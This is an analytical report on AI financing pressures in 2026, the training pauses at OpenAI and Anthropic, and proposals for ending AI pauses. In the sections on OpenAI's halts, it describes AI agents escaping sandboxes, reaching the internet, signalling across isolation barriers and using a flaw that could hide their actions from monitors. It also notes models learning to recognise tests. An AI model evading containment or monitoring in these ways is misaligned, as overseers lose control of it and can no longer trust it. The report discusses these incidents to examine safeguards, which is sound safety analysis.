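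OpenAI is under more pressure. Its annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal target. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters says in *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* that it could not immediately verify them. OpenAI also cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it was seeking.

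OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it is not about to run out of money either. But it has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, and its reserves would cover only about a sixth of that. If revenue stays flat, it will have to find new investors, renegotiate its contracts or cut costs. A developer that shrank a training run to save money would have little reason to say so, and outsiders might notice only when its next model was late or disappointing.

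The Journal's sources blame the weak sales largely on the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, a disappointing model caused the financial problem, rather than a shortage of money holding back the model.

### Several causes at once

Borrowing costs were rising before October. In September the yield on ten-year American government bonds passed 5 per cent for the first time since 2007. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates during the year, for the first time since 2023. Hospodářské noviny's *Sledujeme první větší trhliny v AI boomu?*, a Czech analysis, traces much of the inflation behind these increases to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. Higher rates hurt heavily indebted companies most, which fits the pattern among neoclouds. But a credit spread excludes the general level of rates, so the 5.57-point rise in CoreWeave's spread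 also reflects greater doubt that the company will repay its debts.

Much of that doubt is about whether AI will earn enough to pay for the data centres. Shares fell after the reports about OpenAI's revenue in October and again in December, when CoreWeave lost more than 7 per cent overnight, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). OpenAI is a major customer of the companies borrowing to build, so weak sales at OpenAI make lenders doubt those companies too.

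CoreWeave and its rivals had already lost a third of their value before the elections, so the prospect of regulation can only have made an existing problem worse. Before the vote, Reuters had counted at least 41 local measures in ten states to delay, ban or set new conditions on data centres. After it, newly elected Democratic governors, including Texas's, called for immediate moratoria. Hospodářské noviny expects little effect on sites already under construction but sees a threat to the pace of expansion in later years. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told Reuters there would be "a pacing issue" as companies dealt with local communities, but no large rise in costs.

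The September calls for slower development probably contributed least to the credit squeeze, because chip shares had recovered before the squeeze began. The calls may still have made investors more nervous. All four influences acted within about ten weeks, and no one can reliably say how much of the fall each caused.

### How safety policy and finance affect each other

The new export controls show how quickly lenders can react to a government rule. They require companies in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to get an American licence before buying advanced AI chips. Data centres that already lease substantial computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a separate licence. Within about a week, lenders had held up billions of dollars in loans, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. One was a $6.6 billion loan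 for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The controls are meant to limit China's access to chips, not to make AI models safer. But a law that could halt training until a developer met safety conditions might affect credit in much the same way. Lenders might hold back before any halt began, and they would not have to resume lending when the government lifted it. A conditional pause could then become a slowdown caused by lack of capital that outlasted the safety problem.

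A safety decision can also change a developer's access to money. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it was focusing on safety. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, while OpenAI remained dependent on private investors as the market worsened. Altman's explanation may be incomplete, since OpenAI's steep losses were another reason to wait.

Financial commitments, in turn, make a pause more expensive. Meta must pay for more than $450 billion of leases whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer with similar contracts would still owe rent while its training was on hold, and would need income from existing models to pay it. Governments also have a reason to hesitate, because a long mandatory halt could risk a recession. Bloomberg Economics, cited by NDTV, estimates that AI-related investment accounts for about half of recent American economic growth.

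Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day it announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, WPXI reported. This rise is consistent with the September sell-off, because an industry-wide slowdown would reduce demand for chips, while a short delay at one company would not necessarily cancel any orders. Anthropic's shares had also swung widely since the listing, so a single day's rise is poor evidence that investors value caution.

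### The lag before capacity falls

Share prices and credit spreads show what investors expect to earn and how likely they think a default is. Neither measures how fast researchers are improving models. CoreWeave's spread can rise because of a permit dispute or an oil shock while OpenAI and Anthropic run the same experiments as before, on chips they have already rented.

Computing capacity will also respond slowly. The five largest spenders have more than $3 trillion of future commitments, including about $1.3 trillion of leases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Not all of this is for data centres, and some payments stretch over decades. Suppliers of memory for AI systems have sold almost all of their output for 2027 and 2028, and a grid connection takes years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. The largest sites take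 two years to build, so most of the capacity that companies fail to order in late 2026 would be missing in 2028 or later, when credit could be cheap again.

Hospodářské noviny treats lower government bond yields and stable credit spreads as near-term signs of recovery. It says a lasting recovery depends on whether the large cloud companies earn money from their investments and keep raising their AI budgets. An unsecured CoreWeave bond sale at close to the rate on its chip-backed loans, or new lending for the stalled Asian projects, would be a more direct sign. A rebound in a few shares would mean less, since Anthropic traded 45 per cent above its offer price on 3 December, hours before the latest fall in CoreWeave.

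## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI halted part of its training in August 2026 and again in September, restarting within weeks both times. Anthropic suspended some tests and training environments during the summer, and later postponed pretraining its next model from November until January 2027. Both companies gave safety, not money, as the reason, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

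Three of the four halts followed incidents in which AI agents left their closed training and testing environments and reached outside systems without permission. Anthropic says no incident prompted the fourth, the postponed pretraining.

| | What stopped | Condition for restarting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | More secure research environments; for the largest run, also more evidence of alignment | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
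| **OpenAI, September** | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days, until 1 October |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | None reported | Several weeks |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

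### OpenAI's August halt

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The model can take real actions at this stage, so a badly sealed environment matters more than in pretraining, when the model only learns to predict text.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face in July, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Karnofsky proposed triggers like the second, based on a capability rather than an accident, for if-then commitments.

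OpenAI had already stopped some other work after the Hugging Face attack, when it barred frontier models in its research clusters from running jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It later provided a more restricted way to run code and assessed jobs one at a time. Some Astra training met the new security standards fairly soon, but a significant number of jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to upgraded environments. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment research so that the halt would delay that work less than the rest.

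The largest planned reinforcement learning run had a further condition. While it was on hold, OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the model behaved, check the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This wording describes the kind of evidence OpenAI wanted but not how much would be enough. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August.

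By then OpenAI had isolated untrusted code more strictly, reduced standing access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It had also extended its monitoring. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

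The 30-minute rule is in effect a small conditional pause that any serious alert can start, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Help Net Security's account of these measures comes from OpenAI, which also said the work had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

### The second pause, in September

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run had restarted, because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the same date for the incident, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet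 After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake.

OpenAI had spent much of August trying to prevent this kind of escape. The work may have prevented other escapes, and the company said it contained this one. But OpenAI had considered its defences good enough for its largest run, and about three weeks later it no longer trusted them to contain its most capable models.

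In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for those models, according to the Press Trust of India. Inference means running a trained model. Customers apparently kept their access to released models, since OpenAI mentioned only reinforcement learning and internal inference when it described the restart. The company also delayed the release of its newest model.

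OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). In an interview carried in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, approved of the decision to take more time. But she pointed out that there is no settled science of how to develop such systems safely, so companies improvise and weigh the evidence differently. A condition that depends on a company's confidence can therefore be stricter at one company than at another, even if both are sincere.

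Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it then made repairs, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access for frontier training.

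One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore also made some software outside OpenAI safer.

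The Tribune quotes OpenAI's conclusion from the tests, which was only that the company had found no easy way for agents to get online and hide their activity from its monitors. Agents might still get online by a difficult route, or by an easy one that the monitors would notice. This standard may be sensible, but it relies heavily on the monitors.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. If OpenAI fixed the monitoring weakness only after 1 October, it restarted training with a serious flaw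 in the protection it was relying on.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed, so outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand.

### Anthropic's summer halt

Much less is known about the terms of Anthropic's first halt. After failures in its own cybersecurity tests, the company suspended certain pre-release model evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* takes this from Anthropic's listing prospectus and mentions no restart condition or end date. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that the pause in the training environments had lasted several weeks.

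Suspending evaluations can harm safety in a way that suspending training doesn't. The tests were dangerous because they gave models a reason to attack computer systems, but Anthropic also used them to measure its models' ability to do so. While the tests were on hold, the company would have had less evidence about any model it was preparing to release.

### The postponed pretraining run

Anthropic disclosed its second halt in the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October, which the press reported the same day. Shortly before the filing, it had decided to delay pretraining its next frontier model by over a month, according to passages quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a highly critical essay by a software developer. The stated purpose was to protect the model's weights and Anthropic's other intellectual property from theft.

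In October, Anthropic postponed a training run that it had planned to start in November. NDTV describes this as a pause in training, but the run had not started. Postponing a run is cheaper than stopping one halfway because the hardware reserved for it doesn't have to stand idle if other work can use it.

Anthropic made the disclosure in the section on risk factors, where a company lists what could hurt its shareholders. It warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Amodei gave more detail in his essay of 30 November, including a new start date in January and a second purpose, better alignment. A move from November to January could be a delay of one to three months, and the only firmer figure is Amodei's "at least six weeks".

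Amodei says the delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. The plan therefore has a minimum length, as the pause in the 2023 open letter did, and an exit condition, which the letter lacked. No event or test result triggered the delay. According to WPXI, Amodei told readers that the company had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continues during the postponement. This affects how much the delay slows progress. If Anthropic's training compute grows at the frontier trend of 5x a year, the company will have about 20 per cent more compute after six weeks. If its algorithms improve 3x a year, they will be about 14 per cent more efficient. A run that began six weeks late and used both gains could produce a better model than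 the one originally planned, which would put the company roughly back on its old path. The postponement slows progress for longer only if researchers do less capability work during it, or if Anthropic does not use the extra compute for training.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has already moved dozens of staff to safety work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that more than 100 others are following. These people would otherwise have been building and running new models, so the transfer probably slows capability work as well as helping safety. How much it slows capability work depends on the size of the teams they left.

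Amodei lists several other uses of the time:

- Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He considers the number typical of what AI-assisted searches are finding across the industry.
- It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments.
- It is replacing outside software with programs written in-house, with Claude's help.
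- It is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment.
- It assesses whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

The first two are at least partly complete, while the software and the training data are still unfinished. The significance of the 18,000 issues is hard to judge without knowing how many were serious. Most of these measures protect the model from thieves or attackers. Anthropic can check fairly directly whether a cluster is harder to break into, but it is much harder to tell whether a model not yet trained will be better aligned. If the company is ready on security in January but unsure about alignment, the second half of its condition will be much harder to apply.

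Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Tech Trenches describes the hold as covering only some newer models. Amodei had written in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Those four months may have set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay, because the model was already finished.

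### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. During those 14 days, staff may still use the model for security and safety research if Anthropic has found it safe to use internally.

The rule is a response to **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which no people would be involved, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. He thinks AI may be capable of it in the near future. He compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding out of control. He presents the 14-day period as a first step towards a legal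 requirement of 60 to 90 days.

A two-week wait by itself slows research very little. If, for example, a new model lets researchers work 20 per cent faster than its predecessor did, they lose only two to three days of progress by waiting 14 days for it, because they can still use the predecessor. The loss would be larger if each model contributed much more than the last. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI.

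The rule is more useful for giving researchers time to look for deception or other bad behaviour before the model writes code or designs experiments for its successor. Two weeks may be enough to catch an obvious fault, but it is short for studying how a model behaves over tasks that take days. Unlike the pretraining delay, the rule as described is a time-limited pause, because the end of the wait doesn't depend on what the researchers find.

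It may also be hard to say which work is exempt. Better methods for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make it both safer and more capable, so staff would have to decide whether to count them as safety research. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to exempt such work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and notes the company's warning that it would lose to rivals without it. He also understands the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would invite outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The 14-day wait and the pretraining delay go somewhat further, since Anthropic adopted both on its own.

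### What people outside can confirm

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay had happened. Outsiders did not see the original schedule and will not see the run begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The same objection applies to the 14-day wait, because Amodei does not describe anyone checking which jobs used the new model or publishing a record of them.

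The available evidence differs from claim to claim.

| Company's claim | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI found unknown flaws while testing its defences** | Brotli has a public record of one flaw and has released corrected versions |
| **OpenAI patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards** | METR and Redwood found weaknesses but have not verified the patches |
| **OpenAI improved its monitoring and barred internet access for frontier training** | OpenAI's word only |
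| **Anthropic postponed pretraining** | Anthropic's word, but given in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk |
| **Anthropic moved staff, restricted its clusters and fixed 18,000 issues** | Amodei's word only |

The prospectus is the best evidence that the postponement was real. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also had little reason to invent a delay that it disclosed as bad news for investors just before asking them for money. The prospectus doesn't show that the original date was realistic. A run due in November might have slipped anyway because of late chips or an unfinished design, and a company could describe some of that slippage as caution.

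Tech Trenches also suspects that the timing was commercial. Anthropic told investors in October that the delay was a risk, listed its shares on 19 November and presented the delay as a safety measure 11 days later. Tech Trenches admits it has no proof that anyone planned this sequence. The pattern is weak evidence of a motive, because Anthropic releases models and raises money so often that any safety announcement will usually fall near some commercial event.

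Amodei partly concedes the point about self-regulation. He writes that nobody should trust it "as a complete solution" and wants evaluators inside the companies, with access much like an employee's, to judge their safety practices. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, although Zvi Mowshowitz objects that AI companies have not given them the full access they promised. METR's review inside Anthropic ended on 29 October, before the pretraining run had been due to start, so METR could have seen at most the plans for the run.

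OpenAI's reply is mainly that pausing hurt it competitively. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, and called for common industry standards so that a company that takes time over safety does not lose ground to faster rivals, Business Standard reports. This is a fair argument for shared rules, but it does not address the objection about evidence. A company can lose money by pausing and still restart too early, and the more it loses, the more tempting that becomes. Toner makes the related point that auditors whom companies admit voluntarily are "a little bit at the mercy of the company", because it controls what they see.

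### Rivals' releases and Anthropic's share price

Competitors kept releasing models during the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second halt. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was on the market by the end of November.

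Anthropic's customers noticed little, since it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Companies had trained all of these models earlier, so the releases do not show who gained from a pause. If Anthropic loses its position because of the pretraining delay, this will be visible only in 2027, when its next model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

The 15.9 per cent rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November is no better a measure. The delay had been in the prospectus for five weeks, so attentive investors already knew about it. The index company MSCI also added the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them whatever they thought of the delay.

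Mynavi News reports that Amodei's remark about replacing outside software with in-house programs drew attention to Claude's abilities, and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. On the same day, Anthropic also announced that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm relevant to encryption. Investors who bought that day may have been responding to evidence that Anthropic's models were improving, even though its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

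## Conditions for ending a pause

OpenAI resumed training in October once it was satisfied with its own safeguards, and Anthropic plans to start its next pretraining run on the same basis. Neither company had stated beforehand how much evidence it would require. Companies or governments that paused together would need a firmer exit condition, because each would have to accept it in advance and trust the others to apply it.

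Most proposals for limiting AI development describe the limits in detail but barely discuss how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) deals mainly with how they would end. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China cap the computation anyone may use to train one model. Better data and algorithms would still improve models, so the cap would slow development without stopping it. Once the members agree that a condition holds, they raise the cap by a step. He assumes that no member can remotely switch off another's chips, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

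### How treaties end

Finke searched weapons and environmental treaties for a precedent, but none he examined lists achievements after which its members would no longer need the treaty. Most of their termination clauses cover cases where a country wants to leave while the danger remains.

The 1991 START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had a term of 15 years and allowed five-year extensions. New START, a later successor, had a ten-year term. The two governments extended it once, shortly before it would have lapsed, but Russia then suspended its participation and the treaty has now expired. Members could leave either treaty early if "extraordinary events" threatened their supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003,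 and other members still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the closest parallel to a cap on compute, since it set numerical limits on the size and guns of warships that nobody had yet built. After a minimum term, any member could end it for everyone with two years' notice. Several members broke the limits or violated their spirit. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936.

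The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer worked better. Its members did not yet know what to restrict, so they committed to research. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol, and no country has left either agreement.

The weapons treaties probably lack a success condition because their members expected nuclear and biological weapons to stay dangerous. Most supporters of an AI pause expect it to end one day, so they need a success condition, which diplomats have rarely had to write.

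### Four tests for an exit condition

Finke judges conditions by four qualities. An accurate condition is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. A condition preserves sovereignty if a government can still withdraw when its view of the risk changes. A condition has precedent if earlier treaties successfully used a similar one.

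He ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No exit condition** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| **Fixed time limit** | Low | Medium | High | High |
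| **Withdrawal after extraordinary events** | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| **Progress in preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| **A joint global AI project** | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| **Conditions that members specify later** | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it is a poor indicator of safety because it arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. It may even add to the danger, because developers who expect the pause to lapse can use the time to prepare for a larger effort afterwards, and companies know exactly when to lobby against an extension. Development need not restart on that date, however, since the pause can be extended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

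An agreement with no exit condition ends only when all its members consent. That consent would be some evidence that the danger had passed, but one member could refuse and keep the limits in place long after they stopped being useful. International law also lets a country leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

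The medium grade for a period without incidents seems generous. Counting incidents is feasible, since one database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of which involved malicious people. But as Finke points out, a year without incidents from today's models is weak evidence about how future models will behave. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause incidents on purpose.

Of the conditions for ending a pause, only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. Preparedness here means safety research together with society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. It is hard to decide how much progress is enough. A council of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments might weigh unemployment against the loss of control of AI differently from the council. Governments could instead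 give the council a list of research problems to judge, like the unsolved problems in mathematics that carry a prize. Council members would then argue about the list before the pause, while they still had time, rather than about the verdict.

Finke does not grade the return of investors, which ends a finance-driven slowdown, so the grades here are not his. This condition would score low on accuracy, probably lower than a fixed date. Investors come back when they expect profits, and a much more capable model is one of the best ways to attract them, so money may return just as the risk rises. Verifiability would be medium. Anyone can look up bond yields, but no single figure marks a recovery, and Anthropic raised $81 billion during the credit squeeze. Sovereignty would be high, because no government has promised anything and any rich one could end the shortage at home by paying for computing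 capacity. Funding slumps have often ended when investors returned, but there is no precedent for writing such a condition into an agreement.

### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years and that its members set up a new organisation at the start. The organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption, and AI systems acting on their own against human interests. The members would accept or reject the proposed conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This design borrows from the ozone treaties, except that the limits would apply from the first day and only the exit conditions would be set later. By then the members would have seen how the limits affected safety research.

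A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the other members would have roughly that long to respond if an outsider began building one. The notice period is short, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI.

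The plan is weakest at the end of the fifth year. His wording seems to end the agreement unless the members agree on either the conditions or an extension. A country that wanted to resume could therefore reject every proposal and wait. The pause would then end on a fixed date, an approach he graded low for accuracy. He suggests that the consent of only some members might be enough, but a country that lost the vote could still cite an extraordinary event and leave.

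If the compute cap stayed unchanged for five years while algorithms improved 3x a year, a training run at the cap would have 243 times as much effective compute at the end as at the start (3⁵ = 243). The flat supply of compute for experiments might slow algorithmic progress considerably. Even so, the members would probably need to lower the cap during the period, and the new organisation would have to work much faster than its deadline requires.

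### Consensus, proof and public support

Campaigners tend to ask for a pause with no end date. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* rejects the six-month minimum of the 2023 open letter. The group wants work to resume only after broad technical and democratic agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. Elsewhere the page sets a stricter condition, that provably safe AI has become possible. Scientists could agree that test results were good enough long before anyone could prove that a system was safe. Many developers think such proofs are out of reach, so under the stricter condition the pause might never end.

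PauseAI would let an authority approve particular training runs during the pause if developers could assure their safety. Researchers could then learn from larger systems, which partly answers the objection that safety research needs capable models. But the authority would need a standard for approving those runs, and PauseAI does not provide one.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence requires both scientific consensus and strong public support before a pause can end. Opinion polls can measure public support fairly well, although people may approve of or oppose AI for reasons other than safety, such as liking a product or fearing for their jobs. Scientific consensus is harder to establish because someone has to decide who counts as an expert and whether 70 per cent agreement is enough, and the statement doesn't assign that job to anyone.

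Scher and colleagues proposed more specific terms in a 2025 draft treaty. Finke quotes three of them: consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Requiring several conditions together makes a premature restart less likely but an endless pause more likely. If each of the three had an independent 60 per cent chance of being met within ten years, the chance of all three being met would be about 22 per cent. A global project also depends on rival governments creating an institution that could become more powerful than some of them. If a particular country had to be a member, it could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

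### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe a scheme for companies that begins with a test result. It extends the idea of an if-then commitment from one developer to its rivals:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
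4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put suitable precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme has four possible forms. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. In the other three, developers make a collective agreement, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, or a law requires both the tests and the pause. Work stays paused until developers are judged to have reached the thresholds. The developer itself makes that judgment in the voluntary form, and presumably a regulator makes it in the legal one.

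If one company's bad result stops its rivals too, the company avoids much of the penalty for reporting it honestly. But a company that is behind then has a reason to report a bad result, since the leaders would also have to stop. An independent auditor would help with this problem. Another obstacle, which Alaga and Schuett emphasise, is that regulators may treat an agreement among competitors to hold back their products as a cartel under competition law.

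A statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), dated 4 September, calls on all frontier developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties can verify, and to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the capability race. This condition would be difficult to judge because progress on safety and progress on capability have no common unit.

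### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers stop at an agreed level of capability until they can understand and monitor their models better. He would measure that level partly by **perplexity**, a number that indicates how well a model predicts text.

At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain. It is 10 for a model that hesitates between ten equally likely tokens, and 1 for a model that always knows what comes next. OpenAI reports the logarithm:

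log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the text, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on through all n tokens. A lower score means better prediction.

On OpenAI's main test set, which is drawn from the company's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and that model. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this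 range is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling. He has not named a first limit or a date.

He would end a pause after a concrete advance in monitoring, such as a better successor to today's monitors, which often read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). He thinks the need is urgent. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models learn to recognise tests. He also thinks that AI-driven research could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

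Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also improves when a developer finds a better algorithm, but it covers only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from reasoning. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Pachocki accepts that perplexity misses such gains and wants to combine it with other measurements, which would have to capture much of the progress.

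Companies are also hard to compare because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft has scored one of its own models at 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). So a common test is possible, although other outsiders cannot yet check OpenAI's figures.

### Safety cases and evolving limits

Reaching a monitoring milestone would not by itself show that a particular model is safe. A **safety case** is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use or stage of development. It might include the results of several tests, an explanation of why they apply to the new model, and the developer's plan for responding if a safeguard fails. Pachocki wants developers to agree on standards for having critics challenge these arguments before a model's first use.

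By the time a model is reviewed before first use, it already exists and could be stolen. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose acting earlier, by having developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Developers would first have to show that they can still monitor their models. A safety case would be a natural way to present the evidence, and training past the threshold would have to wait for it.

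The two executives also want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, but no condition would end them entirely. They would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely, because a well-intentioned system could still be beyond human understanding and control. Perplexity can be used to compare models with each other but not with people, so it cannot show how far above human ability a limit lies.

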